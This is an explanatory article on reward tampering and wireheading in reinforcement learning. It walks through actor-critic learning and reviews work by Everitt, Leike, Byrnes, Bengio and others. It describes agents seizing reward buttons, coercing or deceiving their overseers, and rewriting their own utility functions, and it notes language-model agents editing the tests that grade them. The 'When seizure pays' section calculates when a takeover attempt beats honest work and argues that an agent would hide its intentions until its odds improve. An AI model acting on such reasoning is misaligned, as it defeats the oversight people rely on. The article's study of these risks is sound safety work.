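# Agents that seize control of their own reward

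## What do the reward, the actor and the critic do in a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment (a game, an office, a conversation) and receives a number after each step. Training makes the agent repeat actions that were followed by high numbers more often, without anyone showing it the correct action. The designers decide what earns a high number based on a goal, such as winning a game or cleaning a floor.

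An agent might raise its reward without doing the task the reward is meant to encourage. If it could reach the machinery that produces the reward, it might set the reward high directly. Researchers have written about that danger since at least 2011. They disagree about how likely it is, and about whether anyone can build a capable agent that has no reason to tamper with its reward.

The reward signal is the number the agent receives at each step. The reward function is the program or procedure that computes this number from whatever information reaches it. The intended goal is what the designers want done. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) makes a corresponding distinction between intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, and observed reward, which is what the agent actually receives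 and the only reward used in training.

### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a robot collects empty drink cans in an office. Its designers give it a reward of 1 for each can it puts in its bin, −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it, and 0 otherwise. A can in the bin could be called a designer-specified reward state, meaning a condition the designers have chosen to reward.

The actor, also called the policy, is the part of the agent that chooses actions based on the current situation, such as closing a robot's gripper. The motors turn, and a can that was on the floor ends up in the bin. A scale under the bin registers the extra weight and sends a reading to the reward function, which here is a few lines of code. The code turns the reading into a 1, which the computer writes into memory. The learning algorithm reads the 1 from memory and uses it to adjust the actor and another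 component, the critic.

The critic, or value function, estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. The robot needs this estimate because immediate reward is a poor guide to what to do. Opening the kitchen door earns 0, but the kitchen may be full of cans. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by the discount factor γ, a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a can collected ten steps later counts for about 35 per cent as much.

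The critic starts with arbitrary estimates, and temporal-difference learning corrects them. After each step the algorithm computes an error:

δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

Here s is the situation before the action, s' is the situation after it, r is the reward signal that arrived in between, and V is the critic's estimate. V(s) is the old prediction, and r + γV(s') is a slightly better prediction of the same thing, because it uses the reward actually received for one step instead of a guess. The algorithm then moves V(s) a fraction of the way towards the better prediction, and this fraction is called the learning rate.

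Suppose the robot stands over a can at the end of its shift, and the critic's estimate for this situation is V(s) = 0.2. The robot grips the can and drops it in the bin, so r = 1. No more reward can come after the shift ends, so V(s') = 0 and the discount factor makes no difference. The error is 1 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate rises by 0.4, from 0.2 to 0.6. If the same thing happens at the end of the next shift, the error is 0.4 and the estimate rises to 0.8. The time after that it rises to 0.9, and with further repetition it approaches 1.

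The estimates also spread backwards in time. Suppose the robot was at the kitchen door one step earlier, where the estimate starts at 0 and there is no reward. Once the estimate for the next situation reaches 0.6, passing through the door produces an error of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the door's estimate rises to 0.27. This new value comes entirely from another estimate, which is why people in the field say that the critic "bootstraps".

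The same error trains the actor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes the actor's update as

θ ← θ + α δ ∇log π(a|s)

where θ stands for the actor's adjustable numbers, α for its learning rate, and π(a|s) for the probability it gives to action a in situation s. The gradient term points in whichever direction makes the action just taken more probable. A positive δ means that things went better than the critic predicted, so the update follows that direction; a negative δ reverses it. For a simple actor that is choosing between gripping and waiting at even odds, with a learning rate of 0.5 and the error of 0.8 from above, one update lifts the probability of gripping from 50 to about 55 per cent.

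The survey traces this two-part design to work by Barto and colleagues in 1983 on balancing a pole. It credits Konda and Tsitsiklis with the first proof, in 2000, that such algorithms converge when the critic is an approximation rather than a complete table. One of their conditions was that the critic learn much faster than the actor, which makes sense because the critic predicts the results of behaviour that keeps changing. A simpler method called REINFORCE has no critic and trains the actor on the total reward actually received, which varies a great deal from one attempt to the next. Methods that add a critic do so largely to reduce this variation.

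But a bad critic can mistrain the actor even when every reward is correct. In the basic design, the reward signal never reaches the actor directly. The actor's updates depend on δ, which is calculated partly from the critic's estimates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls. Arguments about what an agent "is after" often make the same mistake, switching between the reward it receives and the estimate of its future rewards.

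The formula for δ includes the reward as a number, r, but nothing about cans. If a loose wire put a 1 into memory while the bin stayed empty, the arithmetic would be the same. The estimate would go from 0.2 to 0.6, and the actor would become more likely to repeat whatever it had just done. If the robot's own action had put the 1 there, the update would strengthen that action. The learning rule contains no term that would discourage such an action, but that doesn't settle whether a trained robot would set out to take it, which is a harder question.

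### Scoring a plan before carrying it out

A reward function can only score what has already happened. The scale cannot weigh a can the robot hasn't picked up yet, and even δ is only available one step after the action. An agent that compares options before acting therefore has to compare predictions of reward, which the critic learns to make in an actor-critic agent.

This has an odd consequence for plans that resemble nothing in the agent's experience. Suppose the robot somehow considers unscrewing the scale. The reward function might well return a large number once the scale was off, but that fact plays no part in the choice unless the agent's predictions reflect it. The critic's score for the plan is whatever its parameters happen to extrapolate to, and this could be high or low. (Designers can also arrange things differently, by giving the agent a copy of the reward program and running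 the copy on imagined situations. The current reward function then does score the plan, with rather different results.)

Agents differ in how much they look ahead. The dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the standard division between model-free and model-based agents. A model-free agent learns directly which actions bring the most reward. A model-based agent uses its experience mainly to learn a model of the world. It either uses that model afterwards to find a good policy or learns the model and the policy at the same time.

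A model-based agent can plan by using its model to predict the situations and rewards that each possible course of action would lead to. The critic then estimates the rewards that would come after the prediction ends. The score of a two-step plan is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(s₂), where r₁ and r₂ are predicted rewards and s₂ is the situation in which the plan ends. A model-free agent acts without planning, using a policy or table of values learned from past rewards.

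An experiment on rats that Adams published in 1982 illustrates the contrast, though rats surely do not run either algorithm exactly. He let one group of rats press a lever for food pellets until they had made 100 rewarded presses, and another group until they had made 500. He then made the pellets unattractive to both groups by pairing them with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and put the rats back with the lever, which now delivered nothing. The 100-press group pressed much less than before, while the 500-press group pressed about as much as before. The briefly trained rats behaved as if they were predicting the pellet and finding it unappealing, which is what a model-based agent would do. The heavily trained rats had formed a habit, and this kind of habit changes only through new experience.

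Model-free and model-based agents differ mostly in how they would discover a way to capture their reward. A model-free robot would have to fool the scale by chance, and collect reward for it, before the behaviour could become more likely. A model-based robot could predict the reward and fool the scale on its first attempt, but only if its model of the world included the scale and what the scale is connected to. A robot whose model covers only corridors and cans cannot plan to bypass its own reward function. Many practical systems mix the two approaches. The Dyna algorithm, for example, learns a model and uses it to generate extra practice for an ordinary value function.

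### Where an agent could interfere

The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning separates the agent from its environment and treats the reward computation as part of the environment. The agent may know exactly how the reward is computed, but it cannot change the computation at will. The reward function defines the task, much as the rules of chess define the game, so in this framework it makes no more sense for an agent to change its reward function than for a player to change the rules of chess.

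This is a mathematical assumption, and nothing in the hardware enforces it. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the reward function is typically a program running on a nearby computer. The sensor reading travels along a cable, the reward signal is stored in a memory cell, and the critic is a set of stored parameters. A robot with an arm might reach some of these, and so might software with permission to write to the relevant files.

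| Part of the cycle | In the can-collecting robot | What interference could look like |
|---|---|---|
| World state | Cans on the floor and in the bin | Tipping out the bin and collecting the same cans again |
| Sensor | The scale under the bin | Leaning on the scale, or sending a false reading down its cable |
| Person giving feedback | A manager who rates each shift | Misleading or pressuring the manager into a high rating |
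| Reward program | The code that turns weight into a number | Rewriting the code so that it always returns 1 |
| Stored number | The memory cell that the learning algorithm reads | Overwriting the cell after the code has run |
| Critic | The parameters behind V | Editing the parameters so that every situation scores high |

The person appears in this table because designers often cannot write down what they want as code. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning the reward function instead. A user gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, a model learns from the feedback what the user likes, and that model supplies the reward signal. The paper lists four things an agent might interfere with: the feedback, the observation that the reward model uses, the code that implements the reward model, and the machine register that holds the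 reward.

Some of these routes need no physical contact. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself an update that keeps its reward at the maximum. They also cite a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to collect more "likes". If that is true, and the intended task is to serve useful content, they would count it as an existing case of interference through the person.

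Neither paper counts the critic as part of the reward process, and tampering with it has a different effect from tampering with the reward. If γ is 0.9 and the agent fixes the stored reward at 1 for every future step, the discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The critic's estimates climb to 10 and stay there, because the error is then 0. If the agent instead leaves the reward at 0 and sets all the critic's estimates to 10, the next error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, so ordinary learning starts to lower them. To make the edit last, the agent would also have to switch off learning. Until the estimates are corrected, an agent that uses its critic to choose actions would be relying on false values.

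### Gaming, tampering and wireheading

Tipping out the bin, in the top row of the table, differs from the other rows because it breaks nothing. The scale reads correctly and the code runs as written. This is usually called specification gaming, which means that the agent earns high reward in an unintended way while the reward process works as built. In 1998, researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute described training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius, and collected reward on the part of each lap that took it towards the goal.

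Reward tampering is improper interference with the process that produces the reward, including the program, its inputs and the people who give feedback. Leike and colleagues give an example from the video game *Super Mario World*, in which certain sequences of moves exploit a bug and let the player run arbitrary code from inside the game. An agent playing for points could in theory use the bug to raise its own score. They conceded in 2018 that the known examples were somewhat contrived, and thought that careful software engineering might keep the problem small. By 2025, however, language-model agents were modifying the tests that graded them.

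Specification gaming and tampering both disappoint the designers, but the distinction matters mainly because the repairs differ. Specification gaming is a fault in what the reward function rewards, and Leike and colleagues note that a better reward function would in principle cure it. They acknowledge that this may not work in practice, and they reproduce a result from Atari games that shows the difficulty. The experimenters froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the model kept rising while its actual score in the game collapsed. With tampering, a more accurate reward function may not help at all, because the agent is bypassing it or changing it. The designers would have to protect the software, the hardware and the feedback.

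Authors disagree about where to divide gaming from tampering and what to call each. Leike and colleagues use "reward hacking" for both, and "reward gaming" for what others call specification gaming. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from their definition of tampering, as most people do, but they list "specification gaming" among the broad terms for unintended reward obtained for any reason. The narrower sense of "specification gaming" seems more useful, since it separates two problems that need different fixes.

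Everitt and colleagues also offer a test for tampering with the reward function. Whoever deploys an agent assumes, perhaps implicitly, that certain conditions will hold, and that under them the reward function matches the intended one or eventually will. Typical conditions are that the agent doesn't change the source code or interfere with the feedback that trains the reward function. The agent tampers when it influences the reward function by breaking one of these conditions. They treat corrupting the information that the reward function receives as a separate problem with separate solutions.

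On this test, whether something counts as tampering depends on what the designers assumed, which can be hard to determine. In 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects from the judgements of human evaluators. Instead, it learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which from the camera's angle looked like a successful grasp. It seems defensible to call this either gaming or tampering. The camera worked perfectly and the evaluators rewarded what looked like a grasp, which suggests gaming. But the robot also spoiled the evidence on which its reward depended, and designers who had assumed a clear view could fairly call that tampering with the input.

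"Wireheading" is used even more loosely. The word comes from science fiction and is generally traced to Larry Niven's 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy", in which addicts send electric current into their brains' pleasure centres, an idea Niven took from experiments on rats in the 1950s. In its strictest technical use, wireheading means directly setting one's own reward signal high. Everitt and colleagues record two broader uses, one for tampering with the reward program or its output and one for problems like reward tampering in general, and cite the same authors for both. All three definitions cover a robot that overwrites its memory cell, but only the broader ones cover a robot that leans on its scale.

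## Why might such an agent seize its reward?

An agent could stumble on a way to fool its scale, much as the simulated cyclist stumbled on riding in circles. Many researchers expect something more deliberate from a capable agent. It would work out in advance that controlling the reward pays better than earning it, and then act on that. Everitt and Hutter (2016) stated the conclusion without qualification, writing that reinforcement-learning agents have an incentive to "shortcut the reward sensor". The reasoning takes five steps:

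1. The critic learns to give high estimates to whatever reliably comes just before reward.
2. The agent has a model of the world, and the model covers the agent itself and the machinery that produces its reward.
3. With this model, the agent can find a plan that produces the reward without the task.
4. The critic scores that plan above honest work.
5. The actor carries the plan out.

The claim about what the critic learns is close to a description of temporal-difference learning. But several things usually come just before a reward, and the learning rule doesn't single out the one the designers had in mind. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 whenever its supervisor smiles. Being helpful and getting a smile both precede the reward. Steven Byrnes, in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, expects the smile to get the credit because it is the easier concept to learn, comes closer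 in time to the reward and goes with it more reliably. Every smile brings a reward, but the robot can be helpful without getting a smile. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do.)

The agent does not need a detailed model of the reward machinery. To take a reward button from someone, it has to know that pressing the button brings reward and roughly how to get past the person holding it, but it does not need to know anything about its own code.

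However, understanding its own code can give an agent a further reason to seize its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two agents. A simple one connects high reward with doing what people ask. A smarter one, which understands how reinforcement learning runs on its computer, may notice that a certain memory location received a high value at every past success. Writing to that location would then look like a way to succeed at all future tasks. It would also bring more reward, since reward could arrive at every step, forever, even when the agent had no idea how to satisfy anyone's request.

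Knowing its own code doesn't always lead an agent towards more reward. Byrnes describes a part of the reward function that has not yet been active. That part has not affected the critic, so nothing the agent currently wants depends on it, and an agent able to edit its own program might delete it before it has any effect.

An agent can find a plan for seizing its reward only if it has both planning skill and access to the reward. Bengio and colleagues compare such an agent to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish. The cub performs because it knows no other way to get a fish. The grown bear likes fish just as much as the cub did, but it can take them out of the trainer's hand.

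The most doubtful step is the critic's high score for the plan. The agent has never seized its reward before, so the score is an extrapolation. Bengio and colleagues argue that a sufficiently intelligent agent would score tampering highly because tampering really would bring the most reward. They cite a 2022 result by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that, under mild assumptions, the policy with the highest long-term reward involves tampering. But that result describes the best possible policy, and training may well produce a different one. Some researchers doubt that trained agents would want reward at all.

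The last step requires only that nothing, such as a competing motive or a large risk of failure, outweighs the critic's score. Ordinary learning can't block a first attempt, because the error δ arrives only after the action. If that attempt copies the agent onto other computers or rewrites its reward function, the correction comes too late.

### A button on the wall

*Reward button alignment* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a case in which all five steps are easy to see. Programmers connect the reward function to a physical button on a wall and tell the agent that they will press it if the agent does what they ask. Byrnes thinks this would get useful work out of an AGI for a while, but he calls it a terrible plan.

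The agent he has in mind learns continually, as a brain does, and nobody has built one. Its programmers would first let it learn about the world in a closed training environment, for instance from online videos. They would then switch off other rewards, such as a bonus for curiosity, or make them much smaller than the reward for a button press. They might also reset the critic to zero. Then they would give the agent a video feed of the button and press it a few times. Telling the agent about the button would not be enough, just as reading about drugs without taking them does not make people addicted.

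The critic can learn to value a button press because the video feed shows it. At the can-collecting robot's learning rate of 0.5, three presses would raise the critic's estimate for "a hand is pressing the button" from 0 to 0.875. The agent would then want the press, in the sense that its critic would give high scores to plans that end in one.

Byrnes argues that three presses could be enough, because reinforcement learning doesn't generally need many repetitions. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, had to be rewarded millions of times before it played well. But a person who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can plan skilfully to eat there again, including booking a table and working out which bus to take while the road is closed. The person learned from the meal only what was worth having, and used general knowledge to make the plan. This seems right about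 people, but it applies to machines only if their critics can generalise from a few examples about as well as a brain can.

Once the critic is trained, the programmers can offer the agent a deal. In Byrnes's example, a programmer gives the agent a bank account holding $100,000 and promises to press the button if the programmer can later withdraw $1 billion from it. After the withdrawal, the programmer will spend a year checking for law-breaking or other "funny business" before pressing the button. An agent that wants the button pressed has good reason to make the money legally. It doesn't need to care about the programmer, who needs no special skill at supervising AI beyond hiring competent lawyers and accountants.

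All of this depends on the agent having no easier way to get a press, so Byrnes has to assume that it cannot yet brainwash the programmer, steal the button, kidnap the programmer's children or send out copies of itself to gather power. He concedes that this is rather implausible for an agent that can earn a billion dollars unaided, and suggests imagining a smaller project, such as a successful app. When one of these routes becomes possible, the same critic still scores plans by whether they end in a press, but it now compares the business plan with a plan to take the button, which could bring far more presses, and sooner.

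A reader of the essay objected that drug addicts often have other odd desires, such as to stop wanting the drug or to find a better one. An agent trained on a button might likewise end up with a strange variant of the intended desire. Byrnes answered that addicts want to quit because they have many other drives, whereas the programmers have switched off the agent's other drives. If the agent came to want red buttons in general, it would press some, get nothing, and soon learn which button counts. His answer is fairly convincing for mistakes the agent can try out without much harm, but it doesn't address a mistaken plan that the agent can carry out only once.

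### Smiling faces

The button is the simplest designer-specified reward state. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) proposed a more appealing one, human happiness. Hibbard wanted to give machines an unconditional love for all humans. He distrusted fixed laws for robots because he pictured a super-intelligent machine searching them for loopholes like a lawyer. Engineers would instead train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then build this ability into much more intelligent machines as a permanent source of reinforcement, positive when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. He saw some danger in crude measures, and warned that a machine rewarded for average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people.

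Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that such a machine could satisfy itself with a drug that kept everybody euphoric, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He wrote that the proposal would appear to work as long as the machine could not replace people or calculated that it would lose the fight. Hibbard's mailing-list reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), argued that the critic could grow beyond its first lessons, as a baby first loves its mother for simple things like milk and warmth and later values her in a much richer way. He thought an intelligent machine would similarly learn to connect human happiness with family life, freedom and friends. Hibbard wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

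Yudkowsky later changed the mannequins to molecule-sized pictures of smiley faces, and much of the two men's debate was about these. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called the scenario contradictory because it needs a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Yudkowsky answered that the machine's training would never cover this case, because the machine can't make molecular smileys while it is weak, so no one gets the chance to mark one as "not a smile". Once it can make them, there are so many that they outweigh the programmers' frowns.

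Hibbard was surely right that a capable machine could tell a molecular smiley from a human smile. But the built-in recogniser might still give the smiley a high score, because under his plan the engineers would have fixed the recogniser while their machines were still simple.

A machine could seize its reward even if it made no recognition errors. In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard has succeeded, so that the machine counts as smiles exactly the expressions Hibbard would. The machine would behave well as long as pleasing its programmers was the only way to get smiles. But given enough power, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies of them.

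Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, accepted the core of this argument. By then his proposal rewarded "long-term life satisfaction" instead of smiles, and he acknowledged that a machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He never accepted the argument about molecular smileys, which he dismissed as moot.

Hibbard also tried to let people correct the machine. In a 2004 revision, human agreement would continually update how the machine recognised happiness, and happiness recognised this way would reinforce all its other behaviour. Yudkowsky replied that this would only change what the machine mass-produced, to things its recogniser classified as people expressing agreement.

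### Heart rates, exams and satisfied users

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, revived a similar proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. At present, human experts often rate an AI system's answer before anyone has tried it out. Silver and Sutton think this limits performance, because an agent can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happened.

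If a user wants to get fitter, the reward function might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. If a user wants to learn Spanish, it might return exam results. People can also report measurements themselves, such as whether a cake tasted good or how tired they are after exercise.

Silver and Sutton know that pursuing a single measure could go badly, and they sketch a way to keep the reward in line with what the user wants. The reward function would be a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, chooses and combines signals to suit the user's goal, and outputs the reward as a number. Feedback from the user, such as a satisfaction level, would adjust the network as the agent went along, so the user would guide which signals the agent pursued.

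Under this scheme, a reward for making paperclips would change when people showed concern, before paperclip production used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when they notice someone gaming the system. They add that, as with human goal-setting, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has since taken up the programme. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes it as training agents without any human data.

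Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, responded by going through the suggested signals and looking for ways an agent could capture them. The table lists several of his examples alongside the button and the smiles.

| Intended goal | State that earns reward | A way to capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work for the programmers | A press of the button | Taking the button, or forcing somebody to press it |
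| Happy people | Happy faces, voices and body language | Fixing faces in a permanent smile |
| A fitter user | A healthy heart rate | Forcing the user to exercise without end, on pain of death |
| A fitter user | Many steps on a wearable tracker | Attaching the tracker to a paint shaker |
| A fitter user | Long hours of sleep | Drugging the user |
| A user who speaks Spanish | Good exam results | Bribing or threatening the examiner |
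| A contented user | Reports of satisfaction | Forcing the user to give good reports, or altering the user |

Byrnes calls all of these specification gaming. Forced exercise is probably specification gaming in the narrower sense too, because the heart-rate readings are accurate, but shaking the tracker is tampering.

Byrnes gives two reasons why user feedback may fail to catch such things. First, feedback is itself a reward state specified by the designer, so an agent may do best by forcing people to give it or by changing the people. For the second, he pictures the reward function as a mixture of a hundred measurements, such as body mass index, company profits and "likes", with the user's feedback setting the weight on each. He calls this set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every possible mixture would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously, a clever method for choosing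 among them doesn't help.

That reply depends on the premise that every mixture is dangerous. Byrnes supports the premise with examples and offers to find the flaw in any reward function someone writes down, which is a reasonable challenge but not a proof. He admits that Silver and Sutton's description is vague and that he may have misread it, and he thinks a safe reward function of some quite different kind probably exists. His examples also assume that the agent's critic comes to track the reward function closely, which he says may not happen in unfamiliar situations.

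The two sides hardly disagree about present-day systems. Byrnes accepts that engineers can train an agent, watch it misbehave, switch it off, change the reward and try again. He expects this to keep working for quite a while and to make a lot of money. He thinks it will stop working when an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, as people pack a lunch when they expect the cafeteria to be closed. Silver and Sutton's case for safety assumes that the user's feedback will stay honest and arrive in time. That is a fair assumption if the agent can't interfere with its user, but they give no reason to expect it to hold for the superhuman agents they hope to build.

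### When seizure pays

An agent that could seize its reward might still decide not to try, because it might fail and failure might leave it much worse off. A small calculation shows how the decision depends on the agent's chance of success and on how much it values future reward.

Suppose that honest work pays 1 point at every tenth step. Seizure pays nothing at first, because the agent is busy taking control. If it succeeds, it pays 1 point at step 20 and at every step after that. If it fails, the programmers shut the agent down and it never receives anything again. With discount factor γ, the two totals are:

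honest work: γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + γ³⁰ + … = γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰)

successful seizure: γ²⁰ + γ²¹ + γ²² + … = γ²⁰ / (1 − γ)

If p is the chance of success, an attempt is worth p times the total for successful seizure. It beats honest work when

p > (1 − γ) / (γ¹⁰(1 − γ¹⁰))

For a patient agent with γ = 0.99, honest work has a discounted value of about 9.5 and successful seizure about 82, so an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 12 per cent. For an impatient agent with γ = 0.9, the values are about 0.54 and 1.22, and the threshold rises to 44 per cent. The impatient agent needs better odds because it gives little weight to the endless stream of points after step 20, and because the ten-step wait for an honest point reduces that point's value less than the twenty-step wait for a stolen one.

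The patient agent's threshold depends a good deal on the penalty for failure. If a failed attempt only wasted the twenty steps, and the agent could then go back to work, the threshold would drop from 12 per cent to about 2 per cent. The impatient agent's threshold would drop only from 44 per cent to about 41 per cent, because permanent shutdown takes away later rewards, to which it gives little weight.

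Even a patient agent whose chances are above the threshold may prefer to wait. Suppose its chance of success is 20 per cent today and will be 90 per cent after another 100 steps. An attempt today is worth about 16. Working honestly for 100 steps and then attempting it is worth about 33, of which the honest work contributes only 6.

Bengio and colleagues reach the same conclusion without the arithmetic. If people would shut the agent down if they discovered it had tampered with its reward, the agent does best to wait and hide its intentions until it has a workable plan for taking control. A reader of *Magical Categories* made a related point about the smiles. A weak machine can earn only a few smiles by pleasing its programmers, a trivial number compared with what it could manufacture later, so its main reason to behave well would be to keep the programmers fooled.

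This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. While the odds stayed poor, an agent waiting for better ones would look the same as an agent with no wish to seize its reward. The calculation doesn't distinguish between them, and it assumes that the critic values an outcome the agent has never experienced roughly correctly.

### The button and the wire

Taking control of the button is different from wireheading in the strict sense. In the discussion under his essay, Byrnes insists that his agent wants the button to be pressed and doesn't necessarily want the reward signal. Similarly, a hungry person can want to eat without wanting the reward that eating produces in the brain.

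Byrnes illustrates the difference with an agent that gets a reward when a button is pressed. A wire behind the wall connects the button to the computer. Suppose the agent knows all about the wire and even wires up similar buttons for its own projects. It could break open the wall and short the wire to get the reward without a press. Byrnes thinks it may well not want to, because its current critic must score the plan, and that critic learned its high estimates from visible presses. The plan contains no press and ends with a hole in the wall and a ruined button. It would also change the critic, so that the agent would afterwards chase the wire and stop caring about the button, which is a further loss by the current critic's standards.

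If the agent shorted the wire once, its critic would update and it would want to do it again. Byrnes compares this to addictive drugs, which people can understand thoroughly and still refuse to try.

Another participant in the discussion thought this arrangement was too fragile. A very unintelligent agent would be satisfied with a video of the button being pressed, a smarter one would care about the real button, and a slightly smarter one still would notice the wire and what it leads to. Byrnes replied that continual learning solves the video problem, because the agent would watch the video, receive no reward and lose interest. That is true, but through the same process, an agent that experimented with the wire would learn that it produces reward. So an agent's preference for the button is stable only as long as it never tries the wire or discovers by accident what the wire does.

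Bengio and colleagues expect a smart agent to focus on the memory location rather than the button, even without such an experiment. The agent's training history is consistent with both views. At every press, a hand moved, current ran through the wire and a number changed in memory, so the agent could credit any of these for the reward. Byrnes expects it to credit the hand, because it sees the hand move immediately before the reward arrives. Bengio and colleagues expect it to choose the explanation that a good computer scientist would give. Byrnes thinks his agent probably wouldn't want the reward itself, but he says he can't rule it out.

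The programmers would have to protect different things depending on what the agent wants. Locking the memory cell would not stop an agent that wants button presses, since it would go after the button or the person beside it. An agent that wants the number in the cell could get around a guarded button if it had found another way to write to the cell.

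## When would an agent rewrite its own goal?

An agent that can edit its own code could change what it counts as success instead of taking control of a reward button or memory cell. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out mathematically when an agent would do this. It depends on how the agent values the future, so two agents with the same goal and the same opportunities can make opposite choices.

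Their example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The agent also has a utility function, a piece of its own code that rates each situation from 0 to 1. At first this function returns the latest reward. The designers expect the agent to apply its intelligence to chess, but a bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The agent would then give every situation the highest rating, and the only remaining threat to that rating would be somebody changing the function back.

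The command doesn't change the reward. The chess program still sends low rewards for bad moves, but the agent no longer uses them to evaluate anything. Everitt and colleagues therefore don't call this wireheading, a term they reserve for interference with the reward or evidence the agent receives from outside.

### Three ways to value the future

In this model, every action has two parts. One part affects the world, as a chess move does. The other chooses the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step, and an agent that wants no change chooses the one it already has. Changing the utility function also changes behaviour, because the later agent will pick actions that suit its new goal. Ordinary learning doesn't count as this kind of change. An agent that gets better at chess through a standard learning algorithm is still following one fixed rule for turning its experience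 into moves.

An agent normally scores an action by adding the utility of the next situation to the discounted value of everything after it. Once the agent can edit itself, that instruction becomes ambiguous. The agent could rate later situations with the utility function it has now, or with the one it will have by then. It could also predict its later actions from its present policy, or from the policy it will then be running. Everitt and colleagues define three agents:

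- The hedonistic agent rates each later situation with the utility function it will have at that time. It aims to be satisfied at every future moment by the standards of that moment.
- The ignorant agent rates the future with its present utility function, and predicts that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever it does to itself.
- The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts its later actions from the policy it will actually have after the edit.

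In symbols, the three scores for an action are:

hedonistic: E[u_next + γV(present policy)]

ignorant: E[u_now + γV(present policy)]

realistic: E[u_now + γV(next policy)]

E is the average over what the agent thinks might happen, and V applies the same rule to the following steps. The hedonistic agent's V therefore uses later utility functions at later steps, while the other two agents keep using u_now.

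Suppose careful chess earns an average reward of 0.5 per step and careless chess earns 0.05. With γ = 0.9, a steady 0.5 is worth 5 in total. The agent is considering a good move combined with the edit that makes its utility function return 1. After the edit, all moves will look equally good to it, so it will play carelessly.

| Agent | Score for keeping its goal | Score for the edit | What it does |
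|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.95 | Keeps its goal |

The realistic agent's 0.95 is the sum of 0.5 for the present move and 0.9 × 0.5 for a careless future. Any of the three agents would actually collect this same discounted reward after making the edit.

### Why the hedonistic agent edits and the realistic agent declines

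The hedonistic agent's preference doesn't depend on the numbers chosen for the table. Theorem 14 is about a policy that sets the utility function to return 1 at every step. Under the hedonistic rule, this policy scores 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. No utility function in the model can return more than 1, so no policy can score higher. An agent that keeps its original utility function could match this score only by earning 1 at every step. The rewriting agent's actions in the world don't affect the sum, so its score is the same whether it plays well or badly.

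Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent theorem holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts how it will behave after the edit, so the problem doesn't depend on a lack of foresight. Such an agent predicts that it will play badly, but also that its new goal will rate the result highly.

By Theorem 15, the ignorant agent gives the same score to two policies that differ only in the edit they make at one particular moment. It predicts the same later actions in both cases, and nothing else in its forecast depends on the edit. It may therefore edit itself or not. The danger is that it damages itself by accident, because its forecast doesn't account for how damage to its own machinery would change its later actions. A Mars rover of this kind would see no special reason to avoid driving into a rock that wrecks its computer.

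This kind of ignorance comes naturally from the usual separation of agent and environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that an agent separated from its environment has no need to reason about its own parts. Teaching the agent that it has parts might not be enough, because it could model its own code accurately and still score its options with the ignorant rule.

Theorem 16 gives a reassuring result: if a realistic agent starts with the best policy by its original goal, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by that goal. Suppose the agent's current policy is optimal, and the agent considers a successor that would make a worse choice after some possible observation. The agent's beliefs give every observation at least a small probability, so that one bad choice lowers the successor's expected score below that of the original policy, which is also available. An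 agent following an optimal policy won't select a successor that scores lower than an available alternative, so its next policy must also be optimal. The same reasoning applies to every later policy.

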